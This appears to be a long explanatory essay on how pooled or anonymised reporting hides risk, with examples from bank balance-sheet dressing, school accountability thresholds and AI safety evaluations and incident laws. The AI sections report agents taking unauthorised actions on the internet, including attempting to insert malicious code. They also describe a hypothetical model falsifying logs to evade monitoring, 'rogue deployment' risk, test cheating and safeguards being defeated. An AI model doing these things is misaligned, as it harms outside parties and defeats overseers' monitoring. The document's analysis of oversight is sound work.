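A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 7 has a capital ratio of 7%, below the 8% minimum. On the last day of the quarter it sells bonds worth 15, agrees to buy them back three days later and uses the cash to repay debts. If its accountants treat the deal as a sale, its assets drop to 85 and its published ratio is 8.2%. Three days later it borrows again, buys back the bonds and returns to 7%.

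Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that failed in September 2008, used repos to shrink its reported balance sheet. In a repo, a bank exchanges bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back later. Banks normally record this as a loan secured by the bonds, so the bonds stay in the accounts. In a deal it named Repo 105, Lehman handed over bonds worth at least 105% of the cash it received and used the extra 5% to justify recording a sale. Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate, reported in 2010 that these deals had removed about $50 billion from Lehman's balance sheet at the end of May 2008. Lehman reported assets of 12.1 times its equity on its preferred measure. Without the deals, the figure would have been 13.9.

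The remedy is to average assets over every day of the quarter. In the invented example, assets are 85 on three days and 100 on the other 88, so they average 99.5 and the ratio is 7.04%. Averaging only the three month-end figures would not be enough, because the bank could temporarily shrink its assets at each month-end.

Large US banks must calculate one of their leverage ratios using daily averages of their assets, and in 2019 the Basel Committee told large international banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar deals. The simplified ratio for small US banks also uses average assets, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Regulatory Update* (2026). But an average of daily values can hide a week-long breach, so readers also need the lowest or latest value.

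An older remedy is to keep the reporting date secret until it has passed. The US regulator of national banks did this in the nineteenth century when it called for accounts, which is how the Call Report got its name. The dates are now fixed and known in advance. But the FDIC can still ask the banks it supervises for extra reports on dates it chooses, so it could revive the practice where it suspected a bank of dressing up its accounts.

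#### Groups too small to count

Under the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), each state sets one minimum number of pupils for publishing a group's results and another for using them to judge the school. All4Ed, which campaigns for stricter rules, listed these thresholds in *N Size in ESSA State Plans* (2018).

| State | Minimum for publication | Minimum for judging the school | A group of 20 pupils |
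|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 | 30 | Public results, no consequences |
| California | 11 | 30 | Public results, no consequences |
| Iowa | 10 | 20 | Public results and consequences |
| Texas | 25 | 25 | Neither |

Under Texas's 2018 rules, the results of 24 pupils with disabilities at one school could be left out entirely, however bad they were. States can change these rules.

A minimum group size protects pupils' privacy, because a report card showing that all four pupils in a group failed reveals each child's result to anyone who knows who is in the group. It also reduces false alarms, which are more common in small groups, as they are in small hospitals. Neither reason obviously requires a minimum as high as 30. In the example of 25 pupils with a pass rate of 20%, chance would typically move the rate by about eight points, far too little to explain a gap of 65 points with their schoolmates.

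When Ohio cut its minimum subgroup size for school accountability from 30 pupils to 15, the number of schools answerable for the results of Latino pupils rose from 436 to 902, according to All4Ed's *Ensuring Every Student Matters* (2018). The change also brought an additional 20,000 pupils with disabilities into the accountability system.

Congress barred the federal education secretary from setting the minimum number of pupils a group must have before its results count. Education Week (2016) reported an argument by All4Ed, then called the Alliance for Excellent Education, that the secretary could still cap that minimum at ten unless a state showed that a higher one would leave out few pupils. Two years later, many states had minimums of 20 or 30 for judging schools.

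A school near the threshold may also be able to influence which side it falls on. *Falling Below the Line* (2015), a working paper about the previous law, points out that deciding which pupils have a disability is partly subjective. A school with 30 such pupils could escape scrutiny by classifying one fewer. Publishing the number of pupils in groups below the minimum, where privacy allows, would help outsiders spot a suspicious cluster of schools reporting exactly 29 such pupils.

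#### Moving the problem outside the perimeter

Bank D, with assets of 60 and capital of 3, sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, and sells it loans worth 25. The vehicle borrows the money to pay for them, and D uses the proceeds to repay its own debts. D's assets fall to 35, and its ratio of capital to assets rises from 5% to 8.6%. But D has promised to buy the loans back at full price if the vehicle's lenders want their money. If the loans lose 3 in value and the lenders ask for their money, D has no capital left.

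According to the IMF, large international banks had too little capital when the financial crisis began partly because of their exposures through off-balance-sheet vehicles. In December 2007, for example, Citigroup took responsibility for vehicles whose $49 billion of assets had been outside its balance sheet.

Rule makers have responded by basing the perimeter on who controls a vehicle and who bears its losses, as well as who owns its shares. The Call Report rules require banks to take account of contingent liabilities, such as D's promise, as well as ordinary debts. Banks can still look for a structure that falls just outside the definition. A useful further check is to make an institution reconcile its regulatory figures with its published accounts and explain any company that appears in only one of them.

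Perimeters also change for legitimate reasons, and a merger can solve the problem. If A absorbed E, the combined bank would have capital of 66 and assets of 540. E would disappear from the table because A had taken over its debts, including the money owed to its depositors. The IMF asks compilers to mark breaks in a series and, where possible, to state the size of their effect, so that readers can recognise a change in coverage.

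#### Averaging over several years

Combining results can bring small groups back into view. Education Next's *How State ESSA Accountability Plans Can Shine a Statistically Sound Light* examines doing this across several years or several grades. A school that tests ten pupils with disabilities a year has 30 results after three years, enough to reach even the highest of the thresholds above.

As with hospitals, though, combining years can hide a recent decline. If the pass rate of those ten pupils is 60%, then 50%, then 20%, the three-year figure is 43%, which would meet a threshold of 40% even though the latest result is half the threshold. A school that has solved its problem also keeps a poor average for another two years.

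Combining grades within one year reveals a sudden decline sooner than combining three years of results, but it can hide one bad class among several good ones. The choice depends on whether a sudden decline or a single bad class is more likely. A state that worries about sudden decline can combine grades, or it can judge schools on the three-year figure and publish the latest year's figure beside it, with a warning that a single year's results may reflect chance.

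## What do pooled findings about AI developers leave out?

Regulators set the form in which the public sees a bank's Call Report or a reactor's safety indicators. Most of what the public knows about the safety of advanced AI systems comes from looser arrangements, in which companies let outsiders test their systems and the testers decide or negotiate what to publish, although laws have begun to require some reports. Two prominent publications combined findings about several developers and avoided comparing the companies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one in December 2025, and METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the other in May 2026. In both cases, the testers knew which result belonged to which company.

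### A line that follows the best system

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. Before publishing it, AISI had shared its results mainly with government and the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute wanted the public report to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

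Many of the charts use a "best-so-far" line:

best so far at time t = highest score of any system released by time t

This is a running maximum, and it works well for measuring dangerous abilities. If one available system can help someone plan a cyberattack, people are at risk even if the other 29 can't. For example, AISI used 11 tasks to measure skills that an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. An average over all the systems would have understated that change.

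A running maximum has a small upward bias because it picks out lucky results as well as good systems. If five systems all have a true success rate of 50%, and chance typically moves each measured rate by three points, the highest of the five will average about 53.5%. With 30 such systems, it will average about 56%. AISI reduced this bias by repeating most tasks ten times for each model. It also thinks its tests may generally underestimate what systems can do, which would bias the line downward.

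#### Why safeguards need the minimum

Safeguards are measures that stop an AI system from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who wants that help can choose whichever capable system is easiest to get past. The public's protection therefore depends on the weakest safeguard among the systems capable of giving that help. A hypothetical market of four systems shows how far the weakest result can be from the best.

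| System | Released | Able to give dangerous help? | Expert time to defeat safeguards | Best so far | Weakest capable system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | January | Yes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Q | April | No | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| R | July | Yes | 8 hours | 8 hours | 15 minutes |
| S | October | Yes | 1 hour | 8 hours | 15 minutes |

The best result improves 32-fold over the year, but an attacker in October needs no more time than in January. If P's developer withdrew it, the last column would rise to one hour, but the best-so-far column would stay the same.

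AISI's most striking safeguard figure has the same weakness. Its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the safeguards of one leading system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. AISI names neither system, so the figures could show one company improving or a gap between two companies that may have existed all along. AISI also tested both systems on requests about biological misuse, which it describes as one of the most heavily defended areas, and it often found the safeguards on other harmful requests much easier to defeat.

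AISI acknowledges this unevenness. Among very recent releases, it found that some systems fell to basic attacks while others took specialists many hours to break, and it warned that progress can look rapid or muted depending on which systems one measures. It also found that its experts eventually defeated the safeguards of every system. That finding hides no exceptions, but it omits the difference between the system that fell in 10 minutes and the one that lasted 7 hours.

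Readers can't use other published facts to work out which systems are weak. AISI found almost no relation between general ability and resistance to attack among the models in a public competition, with ability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences and which systems it chooses to protect. The most useful fact about a weak safeguard is therefore which company built it, and the Trends Report leaves that out.

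Strong safeguards on the most capable systems have some value even if other systems have weak ones, because they delay when a dangerous ability becomes easy to obtain. AISI calls this delay an adaptation buffer, but it may be short. Open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run, are particularly hard to protect, and according to outside data that AISI cites, they were only four to eight months behind the leading closed systems in late 2025.

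#### Should AISI have named them?

One argument for anonymity is that a list of weak systems would help attackers choose targets. This argument is weakest for the systems that most need attention, since anyone who tried a few products would soon find one whose safeguards fail against basic attacks. A business that buys the same product has less reason to test it and may never learn of the weakness.

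AISI could also tell a company about a weakness first and publish the name after a fixed period. This works for a system that runs on the company's own computers, where the company can repair it, but less well for open-weight systems, because developers can't repair copies that other people have already downloaded.

AISI also depends on companies for early access and help with testing, and some might offer less if they expected a public ranking. The companies received their results, and AISI works with them to fix the problems it finds. But AISI is not a regulator and can't order a company to strengthen a safeguard. A company that ignores a bad result also faces little pressure from customers, because they don't know about it.

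### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concerns a different danger, which arises inside the companies. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Developers use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to write code and do research. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

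Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could release, and METR wrote one public report on the industry. METR assessed companies instead of individual models because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. A rule that required tests only at release would miss that model.

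METR grouped its evidence by whether the companies' internal agents had the means to do harm, a motive to attempt it and an opportunity to succeed. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down.

#### Three facts about four companies

A pooled account of means, motive and opportunity has the same problem that Robinson found in census totals. Each of the two columns below describes an invented sector of four companies, in which two have means, two have motive and two have opportunity.

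| Company | First possible sector | Second possible sector |
|---|---|---|
| W | Means, motive, opportunity | Means, motive |
| X | Means, motive, opportunity | Motive, opportunity |
| Y | None | Means, opportunity |
| Z | None | None |

Two companies in the first sector are at risk of a rogue deployment, but none in the second is, because no company there has all three elements. A report that gave only the number of companies with each element would read the same for both sectors.

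METR had each company's information, so it could check whether the elements occurred together. Readers have to rely on its judgement wherever it anonymised the evidence. Its summary also refers to the companies' agents collectively, so it doesn't show whether the danger was equal at all four companies or far greater at one. The remedy depends on which is true. If all four monitor their agents poorly, the industry needs a common standard. If only one does, its board, its customers and the officials who deal with it need to act.

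#### What METR gave up and what it gained

One of the concessions METR lists is that a company could leave the pilot without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its information. The four named companies stayed, but readers don't know whether a fifth began and dropped out. A company that expected a bad result would have had the most reason to leave, much as a weak insurer has the most reason to refuse publication of its stress test.

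Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it acknowledges was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite "salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety".

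METR's stated reason is that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It had no legal power to enter them and no established procedure to follow. The arrangement let it see models and records that outsiders had not seen before, and the companies had no right to approve the industry report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only minor edits or added information in response. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed a company's approval before publishing an evaluation.

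That was probably a good trade-off for a first attempt. Without it, the public might have had no independent finding about internal agents, and METR says it stands by its conclusions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the result the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date, though METR is judging its own work. But METR said that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability", and that future assessments should have clearer disclosure standards.

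METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but a second industry-wide edition does not appear to have come out yet. In October and November, METR instead published reports on Anthropic alone.

### One company, by name

The Anthropic reports allow a rough comparison between an evaluator's pooled findings and its findings about a named company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses one part of the company's own account of its risks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks later, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

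| | Industry report, May | Misalignment review, October | Research assessment, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Four | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What METR used | Internal models and non-public information | Anthropic's internal risk report | Extensive internal data and staff interviews |
| What a company could do | Leave silently; redact or anonymise its information | Veto or redact the review | Redact non-public information |
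| What companies removed | Some supporting details | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Naming the developer did not guarantee that more evidence would be published. Anthropic had the greatest power over the October review and removed nothing, probably in part because METR had seen less sensitive material. In November, METR had seen far more and could publish much less of it, but it was free to state its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Under the Basel disclosure rules, a bank that leaves out a confidential item must do something similar.

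Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable case for withholding research methods, but it would not justify hiding which company has poor monitoring, because that information does not help a competitor build a stronger model.

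A report that names a company can also compare it with its own commitments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A pooled report can't easily include the second finding because the companies don't share one threshold.

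#### Better terms, with limits

Companies have been changing their terms for evaluators. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, separately from the November assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some safety-relevant material would help malicious users or competitors, so the company lets evaluators see it and publish reasoned conclusions.

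*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing what was redacted. Evaluators with the lowest of three planned levels of access will still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

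The companies also choose who evaluates them. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from them, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* noted that METR accepts access to their models and free use of them for its research. An evaluator that will need a company's cooperation again has a reason to be tactful, whether or not it names the company.

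Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* to relying on evaluators' conclusions alone. The science of these risks is young, she argues, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. An examiner's brief verdict is useful when everyone agrees on the test, as they roughly do when an auditor counts a bank's cash. When they don't agree, other researchers need the evidence to improve the test. On this view, the public needs the evidence about each named company as well as the verdict.

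### What the names showed in August 2026

AISI did name models when one of its own tests went wrong. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

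AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those counts alone don't give a rate, because one model might have had more runs, but AISI published the number of runs for both. The two Sol actions came from a single run, and the 17 Mythos 5 actions came from nine.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
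| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The pooled rate of 8% is far too low for Mythos 5 and too high for the rest. A reader who saw only that figure might conclude that such behaviour was common to advanced models.

The gap between the two named models is still weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the runs were not independent. If they had been, and the ten affected runs had fallen at random among the two models' 78, the chance of Sol having at most one would be less than 2%. But most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured the task in a number of runs, so that an agent wrongly concluded it could not succeed within the rules.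 If more of those runs involved Mythos 5, part of the gap comes from the test.

The zero for the five other models also needs careful reading, because they averaged about nine runs each. A model that took unsanctioned actions in a quarter of its runs would still take none in nine runs about one time in 13.

Despite these doubts, naming the models let outsiders question two specific companies. Readers could also see that neither company sells the configuration AISI tested. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, so the rates are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer would encounter.

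### Averages and grades

Researchers outside the companies also publish scores for named developers and models, and the spread is usually wide. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, measures how often AI agents take forbidden shortcuts, such as finding a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* quoted five of the results: 78% for Grok, 75% each for Gemini and DeepSeek, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The average of those five is 56%, at least 17 points from any of them, so a business choosing a model would learn almost nothing from it. One of the benchmark's authors also said that clear instructions can sometimes reduce the behaviour, so a model's score isn't fixed.

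The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40. IBM scored highest, at 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest, at 14. Without IBM, the average would have been about 36. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the researchers had since changed the criteria and added companies such as xAI, so the fall does not show how much any one company's openness declined. The index also measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could earn points by publishing poor safety results.

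The AI Safety Index tries to judge safety practices directly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the companies. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that the July 2025 index found major developers managed risk poorly or at best adequately. That summary groups together developers whose results varied widely. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five others some form of D, with Alibaba Cloud lowest at D−.

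A company's overall grade is also an aggregate, because it combines grades in several subjects. In December, no company received more than a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control, but two still received a C+ overall because stronger marks in other subjects offset the weak one. The grades also reflect the panel's opinion of what matters. Rankings can change quickly, too. Semafor reported that in a separate rating by SaferAI, a French nonprofit, Meta overtook Google DeepMind in less than a year, although DeepMind's score had been twice Meta's in the previous round.

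### When the cause lies outside the company

Splitting results by company can hide a cause that several companies share. Meta and Google each reported an incident in 2026 in a test that involved Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates the security of AI models. Someone who read only Meta's account would see one problem at Meta, and a table sorted by developer would list the two incidents separately. Readers would see that Irregular was involved in both only if the incidents were sorted by evaluator.

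Such a pattern could be strong without appearing in any company's results. In an invented example, three developers each have 20 tests run by evaluator X and 20 by evaluator Y.

| Developer | Incidents in 20 tests by X | Incidents in 20 tests by Y | Developer's overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| Second | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| All three | 6 of 60 (10%) | 0 of 60 (0%) | 5% |

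When the incidents are sorted by developer, they look like a uniform industry problem, and a regulator might tell all three companies to improve their models. But every incident happened at the same evaluator, X. X may be careless, or it may run harder tests or look more thoroughly for trouble. Giving both evaluators the same test and the same models would help distinguish these explanations. Two real incidents are far too few to support even the first step of this reasoning about Irregular, but they are enough to justify asking what the two tests had in common.

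AISI's incident also needs to be examined by both model and evaluator. It points to Mythos 5 as the model, but all 19 actions happened in an environment that AISI had designed, and the institute accepted part of the responsibility. It had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models grew more capable, and it had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester disclosed incidents on the same day, also involving models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That makes a fault peculiar to AISI less likely to be the whole explanation. Testers could still share a fault, since AISI described its choices about internet access and filters as common practice.

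An incident record would need at least the developer, the model and its configuration, the evaluator, and the number of comparable runs. Readers could then sort the same incidents in several ways and see which explanation still fits the data. If a publisher omits the evaluator's name to simplify the table, or the developer's name to avoid a dispute, readers can no longer see one of the possible causes.

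## What must AI developers report, and what will the public see by company?

AISI chose to name the models in its August incident. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report their most serious incidents to state officials. The officials will know which company filed each report, but the yearly reports they must produce will combine the incidents and omit company names. The laws also require each company to publish its safety plans and some test results under its own name, so the public will know more about each company's promises than about its incidents.

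The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

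### One incident in California

Suppose a large frontier developer uses an unreleased model for its own research. On 1 March 2027 an engineer discovers that the model has been falsifying its activity logs to evade the company's monitoring. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this behavior, which the company concludes materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The episode therefore meets one of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident.

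The company has 15 days, until 16 March, to report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the company had discovered an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it would have had 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The report covers the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. If the company learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

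Cal OES must review the report, although SB 53 gives it no express power to inspect the company or order it to stop using the model. Cal OES or the state's Attorney General may pass the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety, but they don't have to remove the company's name, so a legislator might learn which company it was. A customer or journalist could not learn this through a public-records request, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law and sets no end date for the exemption.

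The first official public document to include the incident would be the annual report due on 1 January 2028, ten months after the engineer's discovery. That report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed since the previous report. If Cal OES hadn't finished its review by then, the incident wouldn't be included until at least the following year's report.

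The company could publish its own account sooner, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. But a company that publishes voluntarily also decides how much to tell.

#### What the annual report might contain

SB 53 doesn't define "anonymized" or "aggregated". Cal OES could satisfy the law with a sentence like "We reviewed five incidents, three of them involving internal use." Those five could have happened at five companies or at one. Cal OES could instead describe the types of incident in enough detail that other developers would know to check whether their own models were falsifying logs. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* expects anonymised summaries of the reports. Summaries would be more useful than a count, but a customer still couldn't tell whose model had falsified its logs.

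The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the State of California's register of reports that agencies must submit to the Legislature showed no early filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for reporting incidents but has no guidance on how the office will combine the reports.

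The California total could also miss incidents. SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate a federal reporting rule as an acceptable substitute, even if that rule doesn't require companies to tell California anything. A company that followed the federal rule could then comply without reporting to Cal OES, which would not review the company's incidents unless federal officials passed them on. New York's law has a similar option but requires companies to send the state a copy of the federal report.

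#### Incidents that may not count

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and covers four kinds of event. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The same is true of a loss of control. The third kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is deception of the developer, as in the example, which requires no harm.

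If a model broke into another company's servers and caused $5 million of damage but hurt nobody, its developer would probably not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer. The law may therefore not cover the break-ins of summer 2026. If so, a count of zero for 2026 would be accurate but misleading.

OpenAI opposed an earlier California bill in 2024, but Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company now wants the state to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation. Developers would look for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This could help companies find more incidents, but it would not by itself let the public see which company had them.

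### What California makes public by company

Each large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if one is, how it uses outside evaluators and how it responds to incidents. The company must follow the framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

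Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller developers need only report basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. So each framework covers a company, and each transparency report covers a model.

Outsiders can use these documents to hold a company to what it has published, but they can't easily use them to compare companies. A committee of the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Each developer picks its own tests and thresholds, so two developers that both report an acceptable risk may have measured different things. Banks, by contrast, calculate their capital ratios in roughly the same way, so readers can compare a bank that reports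 12% with one that reports 5%.

Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, much as banks must under the Basel disclosure rules. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

The largest gap is for models that a company uses only internally. A company must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to someone else, so it would not need one for the model in the example. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but those summaries are confidential too. The annual report only has to cover critical safety incidents, so the public may learn nothing from the state about these assessments, even in aggregate, and has to rely on voluntary work such as METR's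 report on four companies.

Employees who assess these risks can report dangers to the Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation. From 2027 the Attorney General must also produce a yearly report on these warnings, again anonymised and aggregated.

A large developer that breaks the law can owe up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

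### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act's text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's definitions and its duty to publish frameworks and transparency reports.

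If the company in the example also used its model in New York, it would have to report sooner, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's supervisor of banks and insurers. The office may share the report with other government bodies, but the public can't obtain it under the state's freedom of information law. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2028 and will contain "anonymized and aggregated" information, as in California.

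The New York office must publish a list of the large developers that have registered with it, so readers will at least know which companies the totals may cover. The law also lets the office write rules requiring companies to publish more information, explicitly including information after a critical safety incident. The office could therefore require each company to publish an account of its own incident once the danger had passed, without a new law.

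The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois kept the audits in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as going significantly further than those of the other two states. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls it a shift from relying on companies' own documents to independent verification.

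These details come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final law, so some may have changed. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies.

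The audit report must describe whether the company has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and transparency, and explain any material departure. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. The public will be able to read an auditor's assessment of a named company every year, which neither California nor New York provides.

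The audit does not replace public incident reports, because it tests compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. If the company in the example had promised in its framework to suspend any model that deceived it, and then kept using this one, the auditor should record a departure from the framework. If it had suspended the model as promised, the auditor could find full compliance and never mention the incident.

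Developers must report incidents to Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General within 72 hours. The state exempts these reports from its freedom of information law, and its first anonymised annual report isn't due until January 2029. An incident in March 2027 might therefore not appear in an Illinois total for 22 months. *Illinois SB 315*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, gives the same maximum penalties as in New York.

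Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also agreed to accept outside auditors in a voluntary accord they signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord is not legally enforceable, so the public will see an auditor's findings only if the company releases them or a law such as Illinois's requires it to.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three US states. Providers of such models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

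A code of practice, which companies can sign to show compliance, sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California lets a company stop after its first report. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it must show compliance another way.

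The European and American definitions cover different events. The incident in which a model falsified its logs would be reportable in California but perhaps not in the EU, because the model harmed no one and did not breach anyone's security. If a model broke into another company's servers, that might be reportable under the European code but not in California. Adding European and American incidents together would therefore give a total with no clear meaning.

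The European rules give the public less information than the American ones. Neither the Act nor the code requires the AI Office to publish incident reports, by company or in total. Companies that signed the code must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. California's duty to publish has no such condition, so a large developer active in both Europe and California has to publish its framework anyway.

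The EU's fines are much heavier. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Crash reports by company

US regulators already publish incidents by company for another kind of automated system. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order to makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or with driver-assistance systems that steer and brake under human supervision. They must report certain crashes if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA posts each report online with the company's name.

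| Rules | Who reports incidents, and to whom | Reporting unit | Public by company | Public only in total | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to Cal OES | Incident, company or model | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Critical safety incidents, employees' warnings | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident, company or model | As in California, plus a list of large developers | Critical safety incidents | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
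| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, to the emergency agency and Attorney General | Incident, company or model | As in California, plus redacted audit reports | Critical safety incidents | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
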